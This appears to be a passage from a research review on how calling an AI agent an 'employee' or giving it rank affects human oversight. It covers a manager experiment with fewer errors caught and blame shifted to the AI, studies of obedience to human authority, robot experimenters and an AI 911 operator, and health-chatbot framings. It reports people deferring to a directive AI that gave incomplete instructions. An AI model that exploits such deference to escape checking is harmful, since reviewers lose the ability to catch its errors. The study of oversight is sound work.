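In the example with 20 errors, a fall in recall from 0.37 to 0.30 means catching six errors instead of about seven. Precision seems to have fallen too, although the evidence is weaker. Reading fewer pages would not obviously make a larger share of managers' flags wrong, so perhaps they also read less carefully.

The human arm tests whether people relax whenever somebody else has done the drafting. The story gave Alex the same rank and length of service as ALEX-3. At these firms, managers who thought they were reviewing Alex's work did, if anything, better than those with the tool, and asked for less help. The draft's text describes the human effect on escalation as close to zero, which is true on average, but Wiles and colleagues plot a 14-point fall for this group. It is therefore hard to argue that delegation in general makes managers careless.

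### Accountability that nobody can collect

An AI cannot be held accountable, so its share of the 100 points roughly measures the "accountability wedge", the gap between perceived and enforceable accountability. At firms with AI agents on the org chart, that share rose from 19 points to about 27 when the AI was presented as an "employee".

One manager told the researchers about an agent called Kevin. Krass reports that when something goes wrong, people at that firm ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares this to naming a spreadsheet Steve and then blaming Steve for its errors.

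Wiles explains the difference between ALEX-3 and Alex by saying that managers of people assume a subordinate's mistake is "on me", as she put it to The Star, and check the work accordingly. The numbers in the table fit this explanation, but those from firms without AI agents on the org chart don't. At those firms, managers took about six points less of the accountability for a human's work than for a tool's.

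She also suggested to HCAMag that managers assume their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee. This different mechanism, in which people check less because they expect fewer errors, fits the results less well. Managers at firms with agents on the chart reported no more confidence than other managers in signing off ALEX-3's work relative to a tool's, and people who trust a piece of work don't usually ask for a second reviewer.

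It is harder to establish whether the shift in accountability caused managers to catch fewer errors. Managers divided the points after the review, so those who knew they had done a poor job might have spread the blame because of it. The question was also about whom they held accountable, and a manager can think the AI ought to take the blame while still expecting to be blamed. The evidence that least fits a causal link comes from a check on firm size. At firms with up to 1,000 employees, the AI employee label moved about six points of accountability away from the manager and almost as many towards the AI, and the shift towards the AI is among the most statistically secure in the paper. But F1 did not fall at those firms and requests for costly review did not rise, so people can apparently blame the AI more and still check its work just as well.

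### More requests for help, and better-aimed ones

Press accounts tend to present the extra requests for review as a second failing. Wiles's co-author Matthew Kropp described them to Rogelberg as "passing the buck", and Wiles told HCAMag that managers were "kicking it down the road". Wiles and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect in a later version of the paper, which the blogger Ragnar Heil summarised in November 2026. They point out that a request for review leaves a record that the manager did not sign off alone.

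The experiment's incentives suggest a kinder reading, because managers were supposed to ask for help if they had caught fewer than half the errors. Wiles and colleagues therefore scored a decision as well aligned if the manager asked for help after a poor review or declined it after a good one. The AI employee label improved this score by 0.20 more at firms with agents on the chart than at other firms, a difference significant at the 5% level. The label slightly lowered the score at the other firms, so the net gain at firms with agents on the chart was about 17 percentage points. The managers who caught fewer errors also made requests for help that better matched how they had done.

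Some of that gain would occur even if managers had no insight into their own work. If 70% of managers caught fewer than half the errors, and managers asked for help at random, raising the share who asked from 50% to 72% would raise the share of correct decisions from 50% to about 59%. A second version of the score, which compared the decision with the manager's own opinion of how they had done, did not improve. So the managers may have been right to ask for help without knowing that they needed it.

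The number of errors left after all reviews matters most to the firm. It depends partly on how many a second reviewer would catch, which Wiles and colleagues did not observe. As a rough calculation, suppose this reviewer would catch 40% of the remaining errors in any document, under either label. With the tool label, the manager misses 63% of the errors and half the documents get a second review, so 50% of the errors would remain (0.63 × 0.80). With the employee label, the manager misses 70% and 72% of the documents get a second review, so 50% would also remain (0.70 × 0.71). The firm would get the same quality but pay for 22 more reviews per hundred documents. If the second reviewer caught only 20%, 57% of the errors would remain with the tool label and 60% with the employee label.

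A second reviewer who assumes that the manager has already read the document carefully may well do worse than either figure. Escalation in a real workplace also doesn't involve tickets. When asking was free, 98% of managers in the tool group at firms without agents on the org chart wanted another reviewer, so the label could hardly have raised that share.

### How far to trust the subgroup result

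Wiles and colleagues randomized the labels, but not which managers worked at firms with AI agents on the org chart. The experiment can therefore show that the label had a different effect on managers at those firms, but not that the chart caused the difference. Those managers were more junior on average, more of them worked at large companies, and their bosses were keener on AI. Any of these could change how a person reacts to the phrase "AI employee".

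Three checks address this by testing whether the label also had a distinctive effect on managers who use AI every day, those in the technology industry and those at firms with more than 1,000 employees. It did not produce the same pattern in any of these groups. For F1, the differences were 0.034, 0.010 and −0.010, none of them significant, compared with −0.084 for the chart. This makes it unlikely that the chart is only a stand-in for firm size or familiarity with AI. However, the checks took one characteristic at a time and left out the manager's rank and their boss's attitude.

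The group was also small. If the survey's figure of 23% held among those who finished, about 190 of the 813 managers worked at firms with agents on the chart, or about 60 for each label. The error bars in the paper's charts are 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95%. At the usual 5% level, the difference between the two kinds of firm is significant for F1 (p of about 0.03) and costly escalation (about 0.004), but not for the manager's own accountability (about 0.06) or the AI's (about 0.08).

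Wiles and colleagues report this comparison between firms for 24 outcomes and describe no correction for the number of tests. Chance alone would bring two or three outcomes to the 10% significance level. Seven reached it, which is more than chance would suggest, but the seven are not independent because F1 is calculated partly from recall, and points taken from the manager have to go to someone else.

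Splitting the managers this way would be more convincing if we knew the researchers had planned it before they saw the data. They had a theoretical reason to do so, because they expected the label to matter only where an AI employee is a real category. In the public part of the registry entry, Bedard lists error detection, escalation, confidence, governance preferences and attitudes to AI as the outcomes, and plans for about 260 people per label, but doesn't mention organisation charts or the division of accountability. The analysis plan is available only on request. According to Heil's summary of the November version by Wiles and colleagues, this was not the main split they had registered.

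The human arm provides a rough gauge of the noise. The researchers argue that having AI agents on the org chart should not change how managers treat a human's work. But the estimated effect of the human label on F1 was −0.014 at firms without agents on the chart and +0.052 at firms with them. For costly escalation, the estimates were +3 points and −14 points. Managers at firms with agents on the chart may take more care over human work. If they don't, chance can produce differences nearly as large as the headline result in groups of this size.

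Wiles and colleagues repeated the analysis with the human label as the baseline and again found that managers at firms with agents on the chart responded differently to ALEX-3. This test adds less than it seems to, because it uses the same statistical model with a different reference group. The key estimates and their standard errors are therefore identical to the original ones, to the last digit.

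That model also probably inflates the effects, because it assumes that managers at the two kinds of firm differ by the same amount under the tool label as under the human label. This can't be right for the AI's share of accountability. The human story contained no AI, so the AI's share was zero at both kinds of firm. A tool's share was 19 points at firms with agents on the chart and 12 elsewhere, a gap of seven. The model uses a gap of three points for both labels, so it underestimates how much managers at firms with agents on the chart already blamed a tool, and attributes the rest of that blame to the word "employee". A rough recalculation from the paper's averages and coefficients puts the rise in the AI's share at five or six points instead of eight, the fall in the manager's own share at about five instead of nine, and the rise in costly escalation at about 19 instead of 22. The effect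 on F1 may shrink as well, but it is harder to recalculate because the model also adjusts for each manager's earlier score.

### What else differed between the stories

Besides the word "employee", the stories differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Someone might reasonably check a new tool more closely than a system their team has kept for six months.

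The stories also differed in who produced the drafts: the manager did so with the tool's help in one, and ALEX-3 did so alone in the other. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the title from the effect of not having written the drafts oneself. The difference could be defended as part of being an employee, since firms that create AI employees do hand over the drafting. But an unnamed tool can also draft documents without anyone's involvement, as a lot of invoice software does, and the experiment has no such condition.

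Neither the six months of service nor the change of author easily explains the whole pattern. Managers at every firm read the same stories, and at most firms these differences had no visible effect. The human Alex had also been there for six months and written the drafts. Length of service could explain the pattern only if it reassured managers about an AI but not about a person, and only at firms that already have AI employees. That is possible if managers there have watched an agent improve over its first few months. A story in which the AI tool had also been in use for six months would have tested this.

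### Sixteen, seventeen or eighteen per cent

The reported figure for the finding varies by source. The March draft and the abstract for an April talk, MIT IDE's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), both give 16%. In May, Kropp and three colleagues wrote about the study in Harvard Business Review, and BCG's notice of that article, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors. The November version by Wiles and colleagues gives 17%.

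These figures probably measure the same fall in different ways. The 16% is the drop in F1 (0.069 out of 0.44), which counts false alarms as well as missed errors. "Fewer errors identified" sounds like recall, which fell by 0.071 out of 0.37, or about 19%, in the March draft. A slightly different sample or different statistical controls could easily change 19% to 18% or 17%. This is a guess, because BCG does not explain how it calculated its figure, but the gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the three numbers.

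Leaving out the subgroup misleads readers much more. The BCG notice and BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), which is about a piece in The Wall Street Journal, both attribute the 18% drop to managers in general. Rogelberg also describes the drop as if it applied to everyone who read about an AI employee. The Star, Krass and HCAMag all explain that the label made little difference to most managers.

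Some accounts also mix the experiment with the survey that preceded it. Rogelberg reports that people in the AI employee group were 7% more concerned about losing their jobs to AI and had 10% less trust in how their firm would use it. The March draft reports no effect of the label on job worry and no experimental result on trust. It does report that managers whose leaders talk about AI as a teammate or employee worry more about their jobs and trust their firm's plans less, and Rogelberg's figures may come from that correlation. In a summary for BCG's research institute, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues likewise list damage to professional identity and trust among the findings of the randomised experiment. The Wall Street Journal notice from BCG instead links uncertainty about identity to how leaders talk about AI. How leaders talk was not randomly assigned, so other differences between workplaces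 may explain the correlation.

Coverage also tends to leave out ALEX-3's rank. The managers who read about ALEX-3 were its bosses, so contradicting it carried none of the risk of contradicting a superior. The experiment did not include an AI titled senior analyst or head of department, or a junior employee who had to review an AI's work. It therefore offers no evidence on whether seniority would make an AI agent harder to challenge.

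## What rank does to disagreement and error reporting among people

The managers in that experiment outranked ALEX-3. The worry about AI agents with senior titles comes from older research on laboratory volunteers, night nurses, co-pilots and trainee doctors who had to contradict a human superior. They often complied or kept quiet when the superior was wrong. But how often they did so varies widely with the circumstances, and some well-known disasters happened after somebody did speak up.

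### Milgram's shock experiments

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for a supposed study of memory. Each volunteer acted as a "teacher" and gave a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. As the voltage rose, he protested and eventually went silent. When a teacher hesitated, an experimenter in a lab coat used up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Uzelac and Yang report in *Obedience to Authority* that 65% of the teachers went to 450 volts in the best-known version.

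Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, and in many of them most people refused to continue to the end. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 versions in which obeying meant giving the maximum shock, and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants gave it. Some of the versions bear directly on rank.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The learner protests from the next room | 25 of 40 |
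| The participant reads the questions and somebody else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves and can only be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves another "teacher" in charge of the shock level | 11 of 20 |
| Another "teacher" suggests the shock level without having been put in charge | 4 of 20 |
| The participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

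The two versions with 20 participants come closest to testing the effect of a job title. In both, the man who called for higher shocks appeared to be an ordinary volunteer with no expertise. More people followed him when the experimenter had put him in charge, which suggests that an appointment by itself can make people more likely to comply. However, the difference is only just significant (p ≈ 0.05, Fisher's exact test). The participants without an appointed leader also knew that the choice of shock level was theirs, which could explain some of the difference.

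The effect of seeing others refuse is less certain than the table suggests. Uzelac and Yang describe a partial replication by Jerry Burger in 2009, in which people who had watched one other person refuse obeyed as often as those who had not. Burger stopped at 150 volts to spare the participants, and 70% were willing to go on past that point, against 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version.

Critics have also questioned whether the participants believed the shocks were real. Dolan (2019) reports in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims* that Gina Perry and colleagues analysed 656 of Milgram's follow-up questionnaires and found that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. Niemi, Machery and Doris reach the opposite conclusion in Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still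 Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They found that obedient and defiant participants reported very similar levels of belief, and they count 20 replications around the world. Both analyses rely on what people said afterwards, when anyone who had gone to 450 volts had a motive to say he had suspected a trick.

Participants who doubted that the shocks were real could still have been deferring to authority. A participant who thought that Yale University would never let a man come to harm was trusting the institution to have checked. An employee who assumes that the company would not have promoted a faulty AI agent is reasoning in much the same way.

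Milgram thought that obedient people stop feeling responsible and see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. Others argue that the participants in his experiments identified with the scientific project and wanted to help it. That would explain why, as Uzelac and Yang note, participants complied less as the experimenter's phrases became more forceful. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, discuss a third explanation, that people dread confronting someone face to face. Across Milgram's versions, an average of 54.61% of participants continued to the highest shock when stopping meant confronting the experimenter, compared with 11.25% when it did not.

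Grzyb and Dolinski's own experiment, with 80 people, bears on whether people obey an order less readily when they have already done some of the work it concerns. Half the participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner before they tested him, so his mistakes were partly theirs. Of these, 77.5% went to 150 volts, the last step in this version, compared with 90% of those who only tested him. That difference could be due to chance, but those who had taught him needed significantly more prompts from the experimenter.

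Recordings of 136 of Milgram's sessions show that participants who obeyed to the end broke the experiment's procedure more often than those who quit. Each shock was supposed to follow a five-step routine that included reading a question, judging the answer and announcing the voltage. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) explains that Kaposi and Sumeghy found people who went to 450 volts broke the routine in 48.4% of their sequences, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams, compared with 30.6% for those who eventually quit. The obedient participants always pressed the lever, so a record of lever presses alone would have made them look like the more diligent group.

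### An overdose ordered by telephone

In 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues tested whether nurses would follow a doctor's order that broke hospital rules. A researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on the label. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. None of the nurses had met him, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules forbade giving medication on a telephoned order. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that 21 of the 22 set out to give the drug, which was a placebo, before a hidden observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse.

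About half of the nurses who complied told interviewers that they had not noticed the overdose. The others had noticed it but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. In the terms used for AI agents, the first group did not check, and the second checked but did not disagree. Encouraging nurses to speak up would not have helped the first group, because they saw no error to report.

The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. Everyday practice had already weakened the rule that should have stopped the nurses, so their behavior in the experiment may reflect habit as much as rank.

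A later study found far less obedience. In 1977, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with an order for an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew. The caller used the name of a real doctor at the hospital, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only two prepared to give the overdose. The researchers changed several conditions at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching material, also cites a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass in which nurses who refused doctors' orders felt more personally responsible than those who complied. Staff who take instructions from an AI agent may likewise be more willing to refuse a bad one when they know the subject well and can ask a colleague.

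### Cockpits

An authority gradient is a difference in rank that makes a junior person reluctant to contradict a senior one. The idea draws heavily on the crash of United Airlines Flight 173 in December 1978. The crew noticed a problem with the landing gear on the approach to Portland, Oregon, and the captain kept the aircraft circling for about an hour while he dealt with it. The first officer and the flight engineer both mentioned the fuel, but neither told him plainly that they had to land at once. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing 10 of the 189 people on board.

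The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain for failing to respond to the low fuel and to his crew's remarks about it. It named the crew's failure to get their concern across as a contributing factor. It recommended assertiveness training for junior crew and more participative command by captains. Airlines began teaching both in the early 1980s under the name crew resource management.

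Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, coded 14,128 turns of conversation from the cockpit recordings of 172 accidents to test the common belief that crews crash because nobody speaks up. Crew members had voiced a safety concern in all but two of the accidents. Speaking up and listening changed over the decades, as one would expect if the training had worked, but only in cultures less accepting of large differences in power. Other things in aviation changed over the same period, so the training may not explain all of the change.

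All of these flights ended in accidents, so the data exclude any flight on which a co-pilot's warning averted a crash. The study therefore doesn't show that speaking up is useless. It does show that a superior has to act on a warning as well as hear it. *Axing the totem pole*, an article from the British medical defence organisation MDDUS, describes a similar case in surgery. A student told two surgeons that they were operating on the wrong side of the patient, but they ignored her and removed the healthy kidney.

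Crews speak up much less in less dangerous moments. In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 airline crew members, who reported staying silent in half of the situations where they could have spoken up. Silence was most common among first officers and pursers (the heads of the cabin crew), even though both rank near the top of the hierarchy. Crew members stayed silent mainly because they feared damaging relationships or being punished, or felt pressure to keep the operation moving. The survey relied on memory, but reviewing an AI agent's budget, where no lives are at stake, is more like the situations it covered than like a fatal accident.

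Accident statistics can overstate the role of fear. The safety board found that crew members failed to monitor or challenge another crew member's error in 84% of 37 crew-error accidents from 1978 to 1990. HuffPost attributed these accidents to first officers' unwillingness to challenge their captains, but the figure also includes people who, like half of Hofling's nurses, never noticed the problem.

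### Operating theatres

Researchers have since staged medical emergencies in which a senior doctor deliberately makes a mistake. In one simulation that Simply Psychology describes, a senior doctor gave 48 paediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order, and 24 followed it. In another, an actor playing a senior anaesthetist kept failing to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin, and 38 of 59 students directly challenged him. The students who had more to think about challenged him more often, contrary to what the researchers expected.

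People also object indirectly, without contradicting anyone. *Facing hierarchy* put eight trainee obstetricians in a simulation in which their supervisor made a decision that endangered a mother and her baby. In some responses the trainees only reported clinical information, while in others they arranged the facts to sway the supervisor. A busy or confident supervisor can easily miss such a hint, as the captain of Flight 173 did.

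An informal atmosphere is not enough to get people to challenge their superiors. In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013) had a supervisor order trainee anaesthetists to give blood to a patient who had refused transfusions on religious grounds. Most complied without question, even in teams the researchers had set up to be non-hierarchical. Specific instruction seems to help more. In *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017), trainees who learned techniques for challenging a supervisor's decision did better in a simulated emergency than those who had only general teamwork training.

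One such technique is the two-challenge rule. According to the medical blog KevinMD (2013), it comes from aviation, and anaesthetists now learn it in crisis training. In aviation, a crew member who gets no adequate response to two challenges takes over the task. Everyone has agreed to the rule beforehand, so a subordinate who takes over is following a procedure rather than making a personal decision to defy the boss.

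### Voice and silence at work

Organisational researchers use "employee voice" for speaking up with concerns, suggestions or reports of problems, and "silence" for withholding them. People may stay silent because they fear how a manager will react or because they expect nothing to change. In *Encouraging Voice Over Time*, Rosen cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Hao and colleagues as evidence that the second reason may be more common. Rosen adds that people speak up more after a manager accepts an idea and less after a rejection. A team with a gentle manager could therefore still stay silent if it has learned that raising a problem achieves nothing.

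Many healthcare workers still stay silent about mistakes, even though their profession has discussed the problem for decades. AACN's *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026) reports a US survey of more than 3,500 clinicians and healthcare administrators, in which only 53% of those who witnessed mistakes said they confronted the person and fully expressed their concern. The share who said they speak up about potentially harmful behaviour rose from 10% in 2005 to 32%. Both surveys relied on self-reports, and a company that sells communication training co-sponsored them. Hofling's questionnaire is a reason to suspect that the true figures are lower.

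### Why good teams can report more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that units with better leadership had more recorded medication errors. She had expected the better teams to make fewer mistakes. Error rates differed about tenfold across the units. A research assistant who did not know these rates then observed the units and interviewed their staff, and the units he found more open tended to have more recorded errors. Edmondson concluded that nurses in the better-led units were more willing to report and discuss mistakes. The sample was small and nobody knew the true number of errors, but later researchers have built a large literature on the idea.

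The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = errors made × share noticed × share reported

Suppose one unit makes 20 errors, notices 80% of them and reports 75% of those it notices, so it files 12 reports. A second unit makes 40 errors, notices 50% of them and reports 20% of those, so it files four reports. Judged by report counts alone, the second unit looks three times as safe as the first, even though it makes twice as many errors.

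A firm can make the same mistake if it judges an AI agent by the number of complaints about it. If error reports halve after the agent is given the title "senior analyst", the agent may have improved, or its colleagues may have stopped checking its work or decided not to report the errors they find.

Edmondson later used "psychological safety" to mean a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a decision, without suffering for it. Members can hold different ranks and still share this belief. In *What Is Teamwork?*, an interview and survey study of a newborn resuscitation team, members often saw their hierarchy as positive and necessary, although differences in experience and leadership style could still make it harder to speak up.

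### Which causes of silence an AI superior could share

Presumed expertise carries over most easily to an AI agent. Hofling's nurses assumed that a doctor had a good reason for the dose, and an employee can likewise assume that an AI "head of forecasting" has considered something the employee can't see. The assumption may be stronger for an AI, which has often read more than any person could. Because the assumption doesn't depend on fear, reassuring people that they are free to object would not remove it.

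An AI agent can also have organisational backing. Milgram's appointed volunteer had no qualification except that the experimenter had put him in charge, and a firm can likewise put an AI agent in charge by giving it the right to assign work or approve spending.

Reporting errors could feel more futile with an AI superior than with a human one. If the agent apologises for an error and repeats it the next day, its staff will soon stop pointing it out. Simulated conversations by Vijjini and colleagues suggest that models in high-status roles may also be slightly harder to persuade. Firms can partly control this by having somebody read the error reports and change the agent's instructions.

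Fear of hurting or angering a superior makes less sense when the superior is software, and typing an objection into a chat window avoids the face-to-face clash that Milgram's participants seem to have dreaded. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, argue that the obstacles to speaking up are mostly social and that AI agents are not part of those social dynamics. They observed 45 intensive care teams in a simulation with an automated ventilator. In the better-performing teams, people were more likely than chance would predict to voice doubts just after consulting the ventilator. However, they were using its information to question human colleagues, and the ventilator had no authority over them.

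An AI agent can have power over people's careers if the firm lets it score their performance or allocate their shifts. Even if the agent has no such power, people who challenge it may fear retaliation from its human sponsor, such as the vice-president who bought it, or worry about hurting the sponsor's feelings. Experiments that put a robot in the experimenter's role from Milgram's obedience studies, or make an algorithm a workplace leader, usually don't include a sponsor.

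## Experiments that put a machine in charge or give it the voice of authority

No senior executive openly backed the machines in these experiments. People often did what the machines told them, though in two of three direct comparisons they obeyed a human more readily. But obeying an order is different from missing a mistake, and when researchers gave Indian health workers wrong advice in an official voice, the workers rejected nearly all of it.

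### Robots that give orders

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) adapted Milgram's method to a dull, harmless task. Participants had to change the extensions of computer files from "jpg" to "png", in batches that grew from 10 files to 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and finally 5,000. Nobody told them how many there would be. The experimenter was either a person in a lab coat or a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and both were called Jim. When someone wanted to stop, Jim urged them on with phrases modelled on Milgram's. After 80 minutes, 46% of those with the robot were still working, compared with 86% of those with the human.

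*Can robots be managers, too?* (Young and Cormier, 2014) describes participants who argued with the robot, or decided it was broken, but still obeyed it. The researchers also suspected that some participants saw a person, rather than the robot, as the real authority, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*. Both reactions would be easy to miss in an office. If an employee complained to an AI manager and then did the work, a log of completed tasks would show only the obedience.

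The 2013 figures, 46% for the small humanoid and 86% for the human, fit six people out of 13 and 12 out of 14. In groups that small, the difference would be only just significant (p ≈ 0.05, Fisher's exact test). *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to other machines. With a disc-shaped robot, 38% of people continued to the end, and with a computer server that had lights and sounds, 50% did. The paper's figures for the small humanoid and the human are the same as in 2013, so it looks like an addition to the original experiment, not an independent repeat.

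Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no sign that the robot's body mattered. They suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has. This is the part of the result closest to a job title. But it is a correlation, and people who had just renamed files for 80 minutes on a robot's orders may have decided that it had authority because they had obeyed it.

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, returned to the electric-shock experiment and found that people obeyed a robot as often as a professor. Twenty people took orders from the professor and 20 from the robot, and 90% of each group pressed all ten buttons on the shock machine. The machine stopped at 150 volts, which Science in Poland describes as the limit for such studies today.

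The equal rates are limited evidence that people obey a robot as readily as a human. With 18 out of 20 people obeying in each group, the true rates could still differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Nearly everyone obeyed the robot, so there was also little room for a human to get more people to obey.

Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) used the file-renaming task again in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, this time with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. Obedience was 63% under the robot and 75% under a human. They call the robot's figure "notably lower" in their abstract, while their university, SWPS, calls it "slightly lower" in its announcement. An experiment would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

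The difference in the pace of work was larger. People renamed an average of 224 files for the robot and 355 for the human, and averaged 82 seconds per file for the robot and 23 for the human. These figures can't describe a typical participant, since 224 files at 82 seconds each would take more than five hours. A few very slow people probably pulled up the average times. Still, people may resist a machine supervisor by staying in their seats and working less, which is harder to notice than a refusal.

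Several things could explain why the robot matched the professor in the shock experiment but fell short in the file experiments. Pressing ten buttons takes far less time than renaming thousands of files, so participants in the shock experiment had fewer chances to reconsider. That experiment also had an obvious scientific purpose, and people may have trusted the university whoever was giving the orders. The file experiments had no visible purpose, and participants had only the experimenter's word that they should go on. Given the size of the samples, the difference may also be due to chance.

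These experiments measured whether people would refuse an unpleasant order, and none contained an error for participants to find. A manager who approves an AI agent's faulty budget usually hasn't received any order.

### People led by an AI emergency operator

In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) put an AI in charge. Its instructions were sometimes incomplete or wrong. The 25 participants had no formal first-aid training. Each walked into a cubicle where a mannequin was bleeding from a deep shoulder wound. A phone rang, and ChatGPT answered as a 911 operator and asked what the emergency was. Participants could say whatever they liked to it but had no other help. Trained evaluators then scored their first aid from 1 to 5.

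The participants let ChatGPT lead. It gave a command in 74% of its turns and asked a question in 62%. The participants gave it no commands, asked a question in only 11% of their turns, and mostly answered its questions.

Its instructions varied from one session to the next. It told 96% of participants to press on the wound but only 72% to keep pressing. It told about half of them to reposition the victim, which can sometimes cause harm. The average score was 2.0, and 20 of the 25 scored 2 or less.

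Participants' trust in the AI was unrelated to how well they had performed first aid. On a scale from 5 to 25, trust averaged 18 among those who did well and 18.6 among those who did badly. One person with the lowest possible first aid score gave the AI the maximum trust rating of 25, while the only person to score a 5 for first aid gave it 14.

Grace and colleagues conclude that people tend to defer to an AI that takes a directive role. That may be true, but callers are supposed to do what a 911 operator tells them, and no group in the study had a human operator for comparison. The AI's instructions also left people little room to take over. Grace and colleagues told ChatGPT to be authoritative, to keep each reply under 30 words and always to ask a follow-up question, and people usually answer a question they have just been asked. In sessions where the AI asked more questions, participants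 asked fewer (r = −0.42).

The participants also had little knowledge to check the advice against. Someone who doesn't know that a wound needs constant pressure will not notice that the operator didn't mention it. The participants therefore resemble a new employee taking instructions from an AI agent in an unfamiliar job more than they resemble the experienced managers Wiles and colleagues studied.

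Grace and colleagues ran the sessions in early 2024, and AI has improved a lot since. UC San Diego reports that a newer system gave better resuscitation instructions than human dispatchers in a comparison based on 12 real 911 calls. If an AI operator is usually better than a human one, callers who obey it without argument are relying on it appropriately. New Orleans was using AI to answer some of its 911 calls by August 2026, according to Northeastern University's *911 gets an AI assist* (2026).

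### The same advice in four voices

To test whether an official-sounding source changes how closely people check advice, researchers have to keep the advice the same and vary who seems to give it. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, did this with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. The workers, known as ASHAs, were all women and supported mothers and newborns in their own communities. They had 15 years of experience on average, and none had used a chatbot built on a large language model.

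Each woman saw mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations with four chatbots. Asked when a baby should get the BCG vaccine, the neutral chatbot answered that the vaccine was due at birth, or within a year if missed. The second added that 84% of ASHAs in the woman's area gave it at birth. The third, "ASHA-Friend-Bot", attributed the same answer to Radhika, an ASHA from the same area. The fourth, "Health-Dept-Bot", displayed the health department's emblem and began its answer with "As per Health Department guidelines".

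The workers liked the peer story best. It won 53 of its 61 side-by-side comparisons with other voices, while the health department's voice won 11. Several women said the department's voice was too strict, and one felt it was checking her instead of helping her.

Each worker then judged four pieces of advice and said whether she would follow them. Two concerned routine questions with a clear answer. The others concerned contested cases in which the official protocol clashed with local realities, such as a family that resists a hospital birth. About half the advice was wrong. Besides overreliance, Wadhwa and colleagues measured calibrated trust, which is

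share of correct advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted (overreliance)

A perfect judge would score 100 points for calibrated trust, and someone who accepts all the advice or none of it would score zero. A negative score means accepting wrong advice more often than correct advice.

| Voice | Overreliance, routine | Calibrated trust, routine | Overreliance, contested | Calibrated trust, contested |
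|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 55.6% | 26.3 | 53.3% | 32.4 |
| What most peers do | 57.1% | 29.5 | 80.0% | −8.6 |
| Peer's story | 90.0% | −15.0 | 100% | −6.2 |
| Health department | 9.1% | 81.4 | 7.1% | 81.8 |

These figures are based on only 244 decisions, or about 15 for each combination of voice, type of question and correctness. Working back from the percentages, the women accepted 34 of 36 wrong answers in the peer-story voice, 18 of 33 in the neutral voice and 2 of 25 in the department's voice. Gaps that wide are unlikely to be due to chance. The women also followed 35 of the 39 correct answers in the department's voice, so they were not simply rejecting whatever it said.

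Wadhwa and colleagues also argue that these effects grew stronger in contested cases, but their evidence is thin. With the peer story, overreliance rose from 18 of 20 to 16 of 16. The regression coefficients they report for the peer-story and department voices are identical in routine and contested cases, so they do not look like the results of two separate tests.

### Why an official voice made people check

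The workers said the formal style made them pause. One said, "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared". Another recalled that when the friendly voice confirmed something she did every day, she agreed without stopping to think. In contested cases, some women treated a colleague's story as evidence. One had never heard the incorrect advice about a missed vaccine, but she assumed it was an update she hadn't been trained on because another ASHA had supposedly given it.

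The wording may also explain the result. In the example of the reluctant family, the department's wrong answer was that its guidelines told ASHAs not to insist. A worker trained on those guidelines could recognise this as false. The peer's wrong answer was that another ASHA had stopped counselling a family when it resisted. That might well be true, and nothing in the training rules it out. Both versions made the same recommendation, but the workers were better equipped to check the claim in the official one.

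On this reading, people scrutinize an official voice more when they know what the authority really says. Hofling's nurses, by contrast, were unfamiliar with the drug that "Dr Smith" ordered. The office equivalent of the health department would be an AI agent citing the firm's expenses policy to an accountant who knows it well. A title such as "senior analyst" instead encourages people to accept the agent's judgment without giving them anything to compare it with.

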